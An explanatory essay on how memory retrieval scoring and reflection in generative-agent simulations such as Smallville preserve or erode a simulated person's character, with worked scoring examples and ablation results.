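# Memory and Reflection in Generative-Agent Simulations of People: What Keeps or Erodes Individual Character

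## What generative agents are and what it means for one to stay in character

A generative agent is a simulated character whose words and actions a large language model generates from a stored record of who the character is and what has happened to it. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea along with Smallville, a simulated town where twenty-five such characters got up in the morning, went to work, gossiped about a local election and held a Valentine's Day party. Researchers have since built similar agents that imitate real people. Game designers want characters who remember the player, and social scientists want stand-ins for the public on whom they can first test a survey question or a policy. It matters, especially for social scientists, whether an agent is still the same character at the end of a simulation as at the start, but what counts as the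 same character is hard to define.

People naturally use verbs such as "remember" and "decide" to describe these agents. Park and colleagues note in a footnote that such language is shorthand and does not imply human-like agency.

### How a language model plays a character

A language model takes some text, called the prompt, and produces text that plausibly follows it. Its training data cover a vast range of human behaviour, so when a prompt describes a person and a situation, the model tends to produce something such a person might say or do.

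John Lin, for example, keeps the pharmacy in Smallville, and his son Eddy studies music. John comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The software assembles a prompt from a paragraph about John, the date and time, what John is doing, and what he has just seen. It also includes John's knowledge that Eddy is working on a composition for his class and likes to walk around the garden when thinking about music. The prompt ends with the question of whether John should react, and how. The model replies that John could ask about the composition. The software then prompts the model for what John would say, and the model writes the line. The model retains nothing about John between prompts, so the software has to describe him again each time.

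So whatever makes John himself has to go into the prompt, which must fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In 2023, the full record of a Smallville character's experiences did not fit, and Park and colleagues also thought that it would distract the model. Summarising the record worked badly. Given a summary of everything that had happened to Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the town's café, the model answered a question about her current passions by mentioning collaborating on events and keeping a café clean and organised, an answer that many café workers could have given.

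The researchers therefore kept the whole record in a database outside the model and wrote software that picks a few entries to paste into each prompt. The software chooses entries partly by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Context windows have grown since then, and a long interview now fits into a prompt. Distraction has been harder to fix. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, cite earlier work in which models strayed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the opening description has less influence as the conversation gets longer.

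When memory is kept outside the model, two texts shape what an agent does, the description it started with and the record it has accumulated, and the record can lead it to act against the description. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in a fifty-agent society in which an agent with an authoritarian persona was given the memories of a differently described agent, while its persona text stayed the same. Its measured behaviour fell between those of the two characters. The experiment does not cleanly separate the two influences, because each set of memories was itself shaped by the persona of the agent that formed it. Still, it is decent evidence that changing an agent's memories can change its behaviour even when its description stays the same.

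Characters are also influenced by instruction tuning, which is not part of the prompt. In this further round of training, a model learns to do what users ask by studying examples of requests and good replies. Park and colleagues suspected that it made their characters too polite and too cooperative. For example, John's wife Mei would greet him formally, ask about his day, and end the chat by saying it was good talking to him as always.

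### The invented town and the real people

Smallville has houses, a café, a bar, a park, a school, a college dormitory and some shops. The researchers wrote a one-paragraph seed description for each of its twenty-five inhabitants. John's describes him as someone who loves to help people and is always looking for ways to make it easier for customers to get their medication. It also covers his wife, who teaches at the college, his son, the neighbours he knows well, those he knows only by name, and a colleague with whom he likes to discuss local politics. The software split the paragraph at its semicolons and stored each phrase as a memory, and these memories were all that defined John at the start.

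From there gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, wrote everything. At each step it produced a sentence describing what the agent was doing, the game engine turned the sentence into movement on the map, and agents who came near one another could stop to talk. The researchers set up a few storylines, including Isabella's intention to give a party and a neighbour's run for mayor, and then let the simulation run. By the end, thirteen of the twenty-five agents knew about the party, and five of the twelve invited guests turned up. The run covered two days of game time but took several real days and cost thousands of dollars in model fees, which partly explains why it was not longer.

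The second body of work starts from real people. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 adults in the United States for two-hour spoken interviews about their lives and opinions. They built an agent for each person by placing the interview transcript in a model's prompt with an instruction to imitate that person. They then gave the people and the agents the same surveys, economic games and experiments and compared the answers.

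### Believability and fidelity

The two projects grade their agents by different standards. Smallville used believability, meaning how plausible human judges find an agent's behaviour. A hundred evaluators each watched a replay of one agent's life, read several sets of answers to interview questions for that agent, and ranked them by believability. The researchers had paid people to watch the replay and write one of these sets in the character's voice. Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023) reports that the evaluators found the agents more believable than the humans pretending to be them. This result is not odd, because believability does not require resemblance to a real person. John Lin is invented, so neither the software nor the person playing him could misrepresent him in the way one can misrepresent an acquaintance.

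Fidelity is how well an agent's answers or choices match those of its source person, the real individual it imitates. An agent can be very believable and still have low fidelity. To explain how a model gets from an interview to a survey answer, Park and colleagues describe a participant who mentions being enrolled in school. Asked whether this person has a supervisor at work, the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no job and therefore no supervisor. That will usually be right, but suppose the student works weekend shifts in a warehouse and never mentioned it. The agent's "no" is then false, even though it fits everything in the interview and sounds like the person. Judges with the transcript would accept the answer, and only the student could correct it.

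An agent can also imitate a real person faithfully without seeming believable. Real people contradict themselves, and they do not always give the same answer when a survey is repeated. If an agent faithfully imitated someone who wants both lower taxes and more of every public service, a judge might well consider it a badly written character.

### Drift

Simulated time is the time that passes inside a simulation such as Smallville while an agent acts and gathers memories. Drift is a change in the agent's character over simulated time that its source person would not have undergone. People change, so an agent whose character stayed identical after a quarrel or a bereavement would be a poor imitation. Park and colleagues expected and wanted their agents' behaviour to evolve as the memory record grew. Telling drift from appropriate change therefore requires some idea of what the source person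 would have become.

Most researchers settle for something easier to measure. Leins and colleagues define persona drift as a progressive divergence of the model's behaviour from its assigned role. This definition is adequate for the 28-turn conversations they study, because nobody's character should change in so short a time. Over weeks, it would count legitimate growth as error. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a narrower definition in *MicroVerse*. Their agents can rewrite their own profiles, and identity drift is the difference between an agent's original profile and a later version it wrote itself. They note that what an agent does may not match what it writes about itself. Leins and colleagues cite similar findings, in which models still answer in character when questioned directly, but the character fades from their unprompted conversation.

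An agent can drift in at least three directions. One is towards the model's generic answers, which it gives when it has no information about the person. Some agents start close to those answers. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographic facts about a participant, its answers matched the generic ones 75% of the time and the participant's own 61% of the time. These figures measure only where an agent starts, but other work suggests that agents also move towards generic answers. Vaid and Whillans (2026), in *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents*, cite analyses in which personas decay towards an average identity as the text in the context window gets longer. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the argument that, with no human in the conversation, a model's character converges on whatever its training reinforced most. *The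 Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a related failure in which the persona remains available in the conversation but the agent no longer speaks as that persona.

An agent can also become more like the people it talks to. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents negotiate, for instance as a customer booking a room and a hotel selling one, and found that some customers began to talk like the hotel. This happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of negotiation, and typically after seven turns or more. The researchers checked only conversations that ended in a completed deal, so the usual measure would have counted every case as a success. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates may well have changed since. The customers' identities were also only a few lines long. Smallville's characters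 had somewhat longer descriptions, yet Isabella's interests also shifted towards those of her neighbours.

An agent can also turn into an exaggerated version of itself. *CoMPosT* (2023) defines a caricature as a simulation that exaggerates the subject's defining characteristics in a way that makes the subject easier to identify. Klaus Mueller, a Smallville student who is writing a paper on gentrification, would be a caricature if he brought up gentrification in every conversation. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar problem in groups, where fixed identity labels predict too much of what agents answer, making members of the same group too alike and different groups too distinct. Both papers deal with agents that answer from a static profile. A reasonable guess is that an agent would become more of a caricature as simulated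 time passes, because each time it acts out its most prominent trait, it stores a memory of having done so, and that memory can appear in later prompts.

For some characters these directions are hard to tell apart. John Lin's seed description makes him a kind man who loves to help, which is also roughly how an instruction-tuned model behaves by default. If he grew more obliging over two days, he might be becoming generic, becoming a caricature of himself, or picking up the habit from his neighbours. Less agreeable characters would make a better test. Ng and colleagues include seven ruthless characters among their twenty-five for roughly this reason. They still cannot say whether a ruthless agent that adopts a scruple is responding to its experiences or to the model's training, because they have not yet run a comparison without personas, which would separate the two.

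### Time without real people, real people without time

Smallville simulates time, but its agents have no real counterparts. One can check whether John still fits his one-paragraph description on the second evening, but not whether a real person would have changed in the same way over those two days. Park and colleagues list the simulation's short length of two days among their limitations and leave longer runs to future work.

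The 1,052 agents have the opposite problem. Each is based on a real person, so its answers can be checked against that person's, question by question. But in a later reanalysis of the same study, a prompt contains only what the participant said in the interview or in other surveys and up to four survey questions, and the episode ends once the model answers, so nothing happens to the agent that could change it. The participants retook the surveys two weeks later as a check on their own consistency, but the agents had no equivalent interval.

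Vaid and Whillans partly combine the two. They describe six consecutive workdays for 300 synthetic employees, have language models rate each employee's engagement, creativity and trust at the end of each day, and compare the daily changes in these ratings with published norms for real workers. However, a single model wrote the narratives of these days in advance, so no agent acts or faces the consequences of its actions. The norms also describe populations, whereas drift as defined above concerns one person. An agent could fluctuate as people generally do and still become a different person.

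The gap matters most when an agent would have to work for a long time as one particular person. An emulated researcher, for example, would be an AI system that imitates how a given human researcher reasons over a whole project, from choosing the question to judging the result. Projects run for weeks or longer, and the researcher's taste and doubts matter as much at the end as at the start, so the character would have to survive all the notes, failed attempts and discussions that accumulate in between. The nearest evidence so far comes from programming. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in long coding sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, concentrated in behaviour tied to identity and tone. Those models drifted from the assistant manner their makers had trained into them, whereas an emulated researcher's character would rest only on a description and a memory,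 without such training.

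## How the memory stream is stored and searched

A Smallville agent's memory is a list of entries that Park and colleagues call the memory stream. Each entry contains a plain English sentence, the time the software created the entry, and the time the software last retrieved it. Most entries are observations of what the agent did or saw nearby. While Isabella works at the café, her stream might gain entries about setting out the pastries, Maria Lopez studying for a chemistry test over coffee, and the refrigerator being empty.

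The same list holds the phrases of the seed description, the agent's plans, and its reflections, which are general conclusions it draws from its memories. The seed phrases have no special marking, so "John Lin loves his family very much" has the same format as an entry about an unoccupied desk. The software adds observations all day but no new seed phrases.

The software has to search this list to build a prompt. When John sees his son Eddy walking in the garden, it runs two searches, one for John's relationship with Eddy and one for what Eddy is doing. A model then condenses the results into the few lines about Eddy that go into the prompt. Because both searches are about Eddy, they would return an entry about John's temperament only if it happened to resemble a question about Eddy. John's own character reaches the prompt mainly through the agent summary, a short self-description at the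 start of the prompt.

### How the software scores a memory

For each search, the software gives every entry a score that combines recency, importance and relevance.

Recency is 0.995 raised to the power of the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the entry. It starts at 1, falls to 0.89 after a day, and reaches 0.5 after just under six days. Each retrieval resets it to 1, however old the memory is.

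Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. When the software creates an entry, it prompts the language model to rate how poignant the memory is likely to be, where 1 is purely mundane, like brushing one's teeth, and 10 is extremely poignant, like a break-up or a college acceptance. The model gave "cleaning up the room" a 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" an 8. The software stores this rating and does not request a new one later.

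Relevance measures how close an entry is in meaning to the search text. The software converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes their cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, treated as vectors. It equals the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Texts on the same subject score close to 1, and unrelated ones score lower.

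These numbers come on different scales, so the software rescales each of them across the entries it is comparing. It subtracts the lowest value from each value and divides by the gap between the highest and the lowest, a procedure known as min-max scaling. The oldest entry then has a recency of 0 and the freshest a recency of 1, and likewise for importance and relevance. The final score is

score = recency + importance + relevance

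The formula in the paper multiplies each term by a weight, but Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1, so the highest possible score is 3. The prompt includes as many of the top-ranked entries as fit.

The importance rating may erode an agent's individual character, because how poignant an event is is a poor guide to how characteristic it is. The rating prompt contains the scale and the memory but no description of the character, so the model rates a trip to the grocer much the same for a passionate cook as for someone who rarely cooks. If the source person were a statistician who couldn't stop thinking about a rounding error in a published table, the entry about the error would probably get a 2 or a 3, because most people don't care about rounding errors. The agent's memory would then favour what matters to people in general, so the agent would start to become generic before the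 model wrote any dialogue.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical run longer than Smallville's, John is ten days in when a customer asks him whether the pharmacy could stay open later, and the software searches his stream. To keep the arithmetic short, the stream in this example holds only three memories, with invented values. Memory A is the trait from his seed description, that he is always looking for ways to make it easier for customers to get their medication. Memory B is yesterday's conversation with his colleague Tom Moreno about opening hours. Memory C is this morning's breakfast.

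| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Scaled recency | Scaled importance | Scaled relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the trait | 240 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.73 |
| B, the conversation | 20 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 2.45 |
| C, the breakfast | 2 | 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Before scaling, the recency values are 0.300 for the trait, 0.905 for the conversation and 0.990 for the breakfast. Scaling turns the lowest into 0 and the highest into 1, which leaves the conversation at 0.88. The conversation scores well above the trait. If the prompt had room for only one memory, the model would receive the memory that John talked to Tom about opening hours but not the one that he cares about making things easier for customers.

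Now suppose the software had also retrieved the trait 20 hours ago. The trait and the conversation would then be equally old, so both would get a scaled recency of 0, and the trait would score higher, 1.73 to 1.57. The trait's score is the same as before, but the conversation no longer gets points for being fresher.

So a trait that the software does not retrieve becomes harder to retrieve. In this example, the trait outranks the conversation only if the software has retrieved it within about the last 23.5 hours. Otherwise, the software adds the conversation to the prompt, which resets the time since the conversation was last retrieved, while the time since the trait was last retrieved keeps growing. Even if the two similarity scores were swapped, making the trait the best match for the customer's question, the conversation would still score higher, 2.17 to 2.00.

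This effect is limited because recency can never lower a memory's score by more than one point out of three, however old its last retrieval is. An important trait can therefore still come back when it matches a search much better than anything else. The process is also slower in a realistic stream, which is full of old, low-scoring memories that affect the min-max scaling. Say that the software last retrieved the trait 30 hours ago, and the conversation leads by 1.91 to 1.73. Now add a fourth memory that the software has not retrieved for 240 hours, with an importance of 1 and a similarity of 0.20. It scores 0, so it will not reach the prompt, but it stretches the recency scale so far that the ten-hour gap between the trait and the conversation shrinks to almost nothing. The trait now leads by 2.54 to 2.45, and it could go about 45 hours without retrieval before the conversation overtook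 it.

The scaling also makes recency matter more in short runs than it would from the slow decay alone. Over Smallville's two days, the raw value never fell below about 0.79, but the software stretched the differences to fill the range from 0 to 1. An entry from the first morning that had not been retrieved since would therefore have scored close to 0 for recency.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), which profiles several memory designs, notes that retrieval in the Smallville design mostly returns verbatim observations, and reflections less often. This fits the example, since reflections are general statements, much like traits. However, a stream also contains far more observations than reflections, so observations would probably dominate the results under almost any scoring rule.

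### What Smallville's agents failed to recall

Searchable memory made the agents more believable. Abigail Chen, an animator, denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv Patel when she had no access to her observations, but could describe his enthusiasm for poetry and art when she did. Park and colleagues converted the evaluators' rankings into TrueSkill ratings, which work much like chess ratings. Agents scored 21.21 without access to the memory stream and 25.64 when they could use their observations but not plans or reflections. Some of the gap is unsurprising, because the interview included questions, such as who was running for mayor, that an agent without memories could not answer.

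Even with the full architecture, the search sometimes missed relevant memories. Rajiv had heard that Sam Moore was running for mayor, but when asked about the election he said he hadn't been following it too closely. That was a believable answer from a busy painter, so only someone who had looked at his memory stream could have spotted the error.

When asked about Isabella's Valentine's Day party, Tom Moreno said he wasn't sure there was one, but that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella there if it took place. The software had retrieved the memory of his plan but not the memory of hearing about the party. The formula scores each entry separately, so it can easily return an entry without the one needed to make sense of it.

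Retrieval may also partly explain why so few guests came to the party. Of the seven invited agents who stayed away, three cited a conflict. The other four expressed interest when the researchers asked them about the party but had made no plans to go. Perhaps they retrieved the invitation when asked about it but not when planning their day, though Park and colleagues do not say so.

In other cases the agent recalled the right memory, but the model added false details. Isabella knew about Sam's candidacy but also claimed that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. Yuriko Yamamoto described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*, an eighteenth-century book by a different Adam Smith. The model had been trained on a great deal of text about the famous Adam Smith, and nothing in the prompt prevented it from using that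 information. The same error could occur in an imitation of a real person whose friends or colleagues share a name with somebody well known.

Agents rarely invented information outright. For every claim to know about the party or the candidacy, the researchers found the dialogue behind it in the memory streams. Agents hallucinated six of 453 answers about whether they knew another agent. When they could not recall something, they generally admitted it.

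Small embellishments could still do damage over time, because conversations also go into the memory stream. If Isabella had told a neighbour about Sam's announcement, the neighbour's stream would have gained an entry about it, and the software does not record whether a remark was true. Park and colleagues mention a deliberate version, which they call memory hacking, in which a user talks an agent into believing in an event that never happened.

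The last failure occurred as agents learned about more places. Early on, many agents had lunch at the café. As some of them learned about a nearby bar, they started having lunch there instead, although Park and colleagues had intended it as a place to meet later in the day. The software has the model choose where an action takes place from a list of areas the agent knows, and this list grows as the agent explores. The agents' habits therefore changed even though they had lost no memories and had no reason to prefer the bar. A person who has eaten at the same café for years does not usually abandon it after noticing a bar, and for some people, staying with the café is a large part of who they are.

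### Other weights and other clocks

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the weights in the code that Park and colleagues released are also 1, and that most retrieval-based memory systems still use the scheme. Anyone reproducing Smallville should check the code first, since small differences in the weights or in how recency is counted can change what happens to old memories.

*Measure Before You Manage* (2026), for example, adapts the formula for agents that write code, weighting recency at 0.5, relevance at 3 and importance at 2. With these weights, the conversation still ranks first among John's three memories, but only by 4.58 to 4.18. The most a memory can lose by not being retrieved recently falls from a third of the maximum score to an eleventh. An old trait would therefore do better, as long as it was important or matched the search.

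The same adaptation multiplies recency by 0.99 for each step the agent takes, instead of by 0.995 per hour, so a memory loses half of its recency after 69 steps. That could take an afternoon or a month, depending on how much the agent does. Memories of a character's traits would therefore lose recency faster in a busy week than in a quiet one.

Mesa-LLM, a software library for simulations with language-model agents, makes a different change. *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory* shows that the library counts recency from when an entry was created, not from when it was last retrieved. This removes the vicious circle from the worked example, but a trait now keeps losing recency no matter how often the agent retrieves it. By default, the library keeps only 200 entries and discards the oldest when a new one arrives. If a developer put the seed description into that list first, as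 in Smallville, the character's traits would be the first entries discarded. According to a comment in the code, it is not a strict copy of the original and still lacks relevance scoring.

*AURA* (2026) weights recency at 0.3, importance at 0.4 and relevance at 0.3. It divides importance by 10 and leaves recency unchanged, rather than rescaling either across the whole list. An irrelevant fourth memory therefore could not reverse the order of two others the way one did for John.

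Each of these systems applies one rule to every character, although people differ in what they remember. An exercise in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) shows how a scoring rule could reflect that difference. Students compare the standard formula with a version that adds a fourth term, which rates how emotional a memory is from 0 to 1 and multiplies the rating by 1.5 if the emotion is negative. A very unpleasant memory can gain 1.5 points, more than any one of recency, importance or relevance can contribute, so an old insult could outrank most of what happened this morning. Two agents with identical streams, one using each rule, would probably seem like different people. An agent imitating someone who holds grudges might need the second rule as much as it needs an accurate record.

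### Learned importance and forgetting

The software never revises the importance rating, so a passing remark about a sore shoulder keeps its low score even if the shoulder later needs surgery. *MEMOIR* (2026) replaces the fixed rating with a running statistic based on which memories the model used in its replies. The paper compares this with RMM, an earlier system by Tan and colleagues (2025), in which a model marks each retrieved memory as cited or not cited. Those marks train a reranker, a small model that reorders the search results. MEMOIR doesn't need that training, and it can store a memory without calling the language model.

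Learning from use makes sense if the aim is to answer questions well, but it may make it even harder to keep someone in character. The memories that a reply draws on are mostly facts, such as a date or a name. A person's dry humour or dislike of being rushed can affect everything they say without any one sentence depending on it enough for a citation to record it. Under either system, such traits would probably be retrieved less often relative to facts over time, in addition to whatever they lose through recency.

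Forgetting rules raise a similar problem. Mem0, a company that sells memory software for AI agents, has introduced a feature that lowers memories in the search results when they haven't been used for a while, without deleting them. According to the company's *Agent Memory Staleness*, recently used memories get a boost of up to 1.5 times, while idle ones sink to 0.3 times. The feature is meant to stop an assistant from bringing up what a user said three months ago when the user said something different yesterday. In the company's own test, it moved the correct memory to first place in three of four cases, but four cases are too few to conclude much from.

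Multiplying scores lowers the ranking of neglected memories far more than adding points does. Suppose that the factors apply directly to similarity and that John's memories have all reached the limits. His trait would score 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.18, and his breakfast would score 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30. The breakfast would rank above the trait even in a search about helping customers. This may be acceptable for an assistant that tracks changing preferences, because old information is often wrong. But much of what makes someone recognisable is old, and it can go unmentioned for a while without becoming less true.

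*REM* (2026) tests a different approach, also for coding agents. When a test fails for the first time, the software shows the agent a record of how an earlier, related task went, then removes it after one turn. Over three runs of 99 tasks each, agents with this memory solved 82 attempts (27.6%), compared with 74 (24.9%) for agents without memory, a difference that could easily be chance. The reductions in token use and time look more substantial. Agents with memory used an average of 374,000 tokens (the chunks of text that models process) per task instead of 452,000, and took about nine minutes instead of twelve.

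Removing a memory after use may also be useful for simulating people. In Smallville, retrieving a memory makes it more likely to be retrieved again soon, which could help turn a character into a caricature. A record that is removed after one turn avoids this effect within the task. But a person's convictions should last longer than that, so the approach suits particular episodes better than traits.

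### Keeping traits out of the competition

A simpler remedy is to retrieve a person's traits separately from daily events. *Towards the "Digital Me"* (2025) describes a digital twin, an agent that imitates a real individual, whose memory stores the person's profile and events in separate parts. The software scores both with Smallville's formula and equal weights, then takes the ten best entries from the profile and the 25 best from the events. John's trait would then compete only with other facts about John, so yesterday's conversation could not push it out of the prompt.

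Even with this separation, if the profile contains more than ten entries, the formula still determines which ones reach the prompt, so a trait that seldom matches a search could become harder to retrieve. Someone also has to decide what belongs in the profile, which is easy for a profession but harder for a habit the person developed last month.

Other designs add more ways to match a search. *GATSim* (2025), which simulates how people travel around a city, searches memories by keyword, by meaning, and by place and time. A commuter approaching a bridge can recall that it was blocked at the same hour yesterday, even if the two entries share few words. This could help keep habits stable when they are tied to particular places. An agent that searched its memory for lunches at noon would find many visits to the café, and might keep choosing it after learning about the bar.

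More elaborate retrieval does not necessarily work better. *Measure Before You Manage* compared its own version of Smallville's formula with simpler rules, including one that drops the oldest material first, by measuring how often a coding agent repeated an action it had already taken. Agents repeated 0.75 actions per task with the formula and 1.125 with the simplest rule, but the difference was not statistically significant. The formula also needed 285 additional calls to the model to rate importance. Only eight tasks produced complete comparisons, and the study has no valid measure of whether the agents solved them, so it provides little evidence about which rule is best. The results do suggest that one should not assume the formula is worth the extra calls.

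### Whether long contexts make retrieval unnecessary

All of these problems arise because the software has to choose which memories to put in the prompt. If the whole memory stream fits, the software can skip the search, and no memory will be left out because of a low score. The comparison of coding agents offers a little evidence for this approach. Agents that could see everything repeated no actions in any of the eight tasks, but they used about 77% more input text than the agents with Smallville-style retrieval. They also took at most 25 steps, and a simulated person who lives through several weeks would produce a far longer record.

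Putting everything in the prompt would have given Rajiv and Tom the memories they were missing. It would not have stopped the model from confusing Yuriko's neighbour with the economist, because the information about the economist came from the model's training. It might even have made the lunches worse, since the agents chose the bar after learning about it.

A complete record can also contain several versions of the same fact. *The Retrieval-First Memory Bet, Re-examined*, from the agent-building newsletter The Production Agent, discusses what appears to be a result from MINTEval, a recent memory benchmark. Accuracy fell as more updates came between storing a fact and asking about it, and the main limits were retrieval and how systems construct their memories. The author's explanation is that similarity search finds entries that resemble the question but cannot identify which is current.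 A model that sees all the versions at once still has to work this out, but it has a better chance because it can compare the dates. Character makes this harder, because an old statement about someone's opinions may be outdated or may describe a conviction from which the person has temporarily strayed.

A very long record might also weaken the influence of the character's description, as long conversations seem to. John's love of his family is described in one sentence, and after a month it might be followed by thousands of entries about shelves, customers and the weather.

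The agents modeled on the 1,052 real people need no search, because each prompt already contains the person's interview transcript and the agents form no memories of their own. An agent that imitates a real person over simulated time could combine the two approaches, for instance by keeping the transcript in every prompt and searching only the memories it has formed since.

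## How reflection turns experience into a self-image

An agent can have every relevant memory in its prompt and still miss what they imply together. Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, the student writing about gentrification, to choose someone he knew to spend an hour with. When the agent could use only its observations, it chose Wolfgang Schulz, a neighbour in the college dormitory. Klaus had run into Wolfgang more often than anyone else, but only in passing.

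When the agent could also use reflections, it chose Maria Lopez. Klaus had spent hours on his research project, and Maria had been working hard on research in a different field. From these observations, the model had generated a reflection that they shared an interest, a connection that no single observation contained. Reflections can also be about the agent itself, and as these accumulate, they give it a self-image that the researchers did not write.

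### The procedure

The software adds up the importance ratings of the agent's latest observations and starts a round of reflection once the total passes 150. That takes about 75 events with a rating of 2, but only 19 with a rating of 8. Agents therefore reflect more often when their days are eventful. Smallville's agents reflected two or three times per simulated day.

Each round begins with a prompt that contains the 100 most recent entries in the memory stream, including trivia such as an unoccupied desk at the library. The prompt requests the three most salient high-level questions that these entries could answer. For Klaus, the model's questions included what topic he is passionate about and what his relationship with Maria is.

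The software then uses each question as a search query and retrieves memories with the scoring formula from the previous section. This search covers the whole stream, so it can return old entries and earlier reflections. The software puts the results into another prompt as a numbered list of statements about Klaus, and the model must infer five high-level insights and cite by number the statements that support each one. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The software stores each insight as a new memory, with pointers to the cited entries.

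The paper doesn't specify whether the model writes five insights per round or five per question, so an agent could gain between 10 and 45 reflections a day.

Because a reflection can cite other reflections, the pointers form what Park and colleagues call a reflection tree. Klaus's tree has observations at the bottom, more general conclusions above them, and at the top the idea that he is highly dedicated to his research. In the paper's example prompt, statement 1 is that Klaus is writing a research paper, and statement 2 is an earlier reflection that he enjoys reading a book on gentrification. The observations quoted in the paper record only that he is reading such a book, so the model presumably inferred the enjoyment, which then became part of the evidence for his dedication. Klaus may have enjoyed the book, but his upcoming deadline would explain the reading just as well.

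The procedure favours some conclusions over others. The questions come from the 100 latest entries, so a trait the agent has not shown lately is unlikely to prompt one. The questions are also general, so they probably resemble earlier reflections more than observations. The searches that feed a new reflection may well return a larger share of old conclusions than ordinary searches, which mostly return observations.

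### Testing the architecture without reflection

Park and colleagues measured the value of reflection with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. At the end of the two-day run, they interviewed the agents with 25 questions, five in each of five categories: self-knowledge, memory, plans, reactions to events, and reflections. Each of the 100 evaluators saw one question from every category and ranked five answers to it, one from each condition, so it did not matter if some evaluators were stricter than others. The table gives the resulting TrueSkill ratings.

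| Condition | What the answers could draw on | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full architecture | Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| No reflection | Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | Observations | 25.64 |
| Crowdworkers | A replay of the agent's life and its memory stream | 22.95 |
| No memory | Nothing from the memory stream | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the agents without memory. Adding reflection raised the rating by 3.01 points, compared with 1.24 for adding planning. If the researchers used TrueSkill's default settings, which the paper does not specify, the ratings imply that evaluators would prefer the full architecture's answer to the one without reflection about 69% of the time, and to the one without memory about 93% of the time. The paper also describes the gap between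 the full architecture and the agents without memory as eight standard deviations. A standard deviation in TrueSkill expresses uncertainty about a rating and shrinks as more rankings come in, so it does not show how much the answers themselves varied.

Maria's answers about what she might get Wolfgang for his birthday show where the improvement came from. Without reflections, she told the researchers that she did not know what he liked, although the two had talked many times. With reflections, she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition, because that interested him. The evidence was already in her memory stream, but it was spread over many entries, and the search could return only some of them. A reflection summarizes such entries in one sentence that the search can find. An agent that imitates a real person also needs reflections, because people rarely state their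 tastes and habits outright.

The ablation provides less evidence about whether reflection preserves an agent's character. The evaluators judged believability, and they could read the agent's entire memory stream, including its reflections. An answer that repeated a mistaken reflection would have looked well supported to them. One of the five question categories also specifically tested reflection, so agents without it started at a disadvantage.

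A more serious limit is that all the agent versions shared one past. The researchers ran the two days once, with the full architecture, and then blocked access to parts of the memory stream for the interviews. The version of Klaus without access to reflections still had observations and plans from two days in which reflections had influenced what he did. The experiment therefore shows what reflections add to an interview, but not how they change an agent over time. Park and colleagues chose this design because separate runs would have diverged and been hard to compare. They think it probably understates the benefit of each component, since an agent that had really lived without reflection would have strayed further from believable behaviour. That seems right for believability, but the design could overstate the benefit of reflection for character, because an agent that had never reflected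 would also never have acted on a wrong conclusion about itself.

Two days also allowed only four to six rounds of reflection, which left little time for conclusions to build on one another.

### How a toothache becomes a trait

Suppose John Lin, the pharmacist who loves to help people, has a toothache. The table shows an invented extract from his memory stream, with the reflections in italics.

| No. | Day | Entry | Cited evidence |
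|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | Tuesday | John Lin is awake at 3 a.m. with a toothache | |
| 41 | Tuesday | John Lin tells Tom Moreno that he does not feel like discussing the election | |
| 42 | Tuesday | John Lin closes the pharmacy counter early | |
| 43 | Tuesday | John Lin is eating dinner alone | |
| 44 | Tuesday | *John Lin has been avoiding people* | 41, 42, 43 |
| 57 | Wednesday | John Lin turns down Sam Moore's invitation to go for a walk | |
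| 58 | Wednesday | *John Lin prefers his own company* | 44, 57 |
| 73 | Thursday | John Lin restocks the shelves while Tom Moreno serves the customers | |
| 74 | Thursday | *John Lin is a private man who finds customers tiring* | 58, 73 |

Tuesday's reflection describes that day fairly. By Wednesday John's tooth has stopped hurting, but when Sam suggests a walk, the software retrieves the reflection that John has been avoiding people, and the model writes that he declines. The refusal then counts as further evidence that he avoids people, and by Thursday the agent's self-image contradicts its seed description.

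Simple arithmetic shows how much double counting can distort an estimate of John's character. Suppose that before the toothache, a fair observer would have put the odds that John prefers his own company at 1 to 9, or 10%. Suppose also that a day like his Tuesday is three times as likely for someone who prefers his own company as for someone who does not. The odds then rise to 3 to 9, or 25%, which is a sensible response to one odd day. If the observer counts the declined walk as fresh evidence of the same strength, the odds rise to 9 to 9, or 50%. Another such event raises them to 27 to 9, or 75%. But if John declined the walk because of the earlier conclusion, his refusal is not evidence about his character, and the estimate should have stayed at 25%. If the observer had known about the toothache, the estimate should barely have moved from 10%.

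The model does not calculate odds like these, and the software does not store any. The software records "John Lin prefers his own company" in the memory stream as a plain statement, whether the right level of confidence is 25% or 95%.

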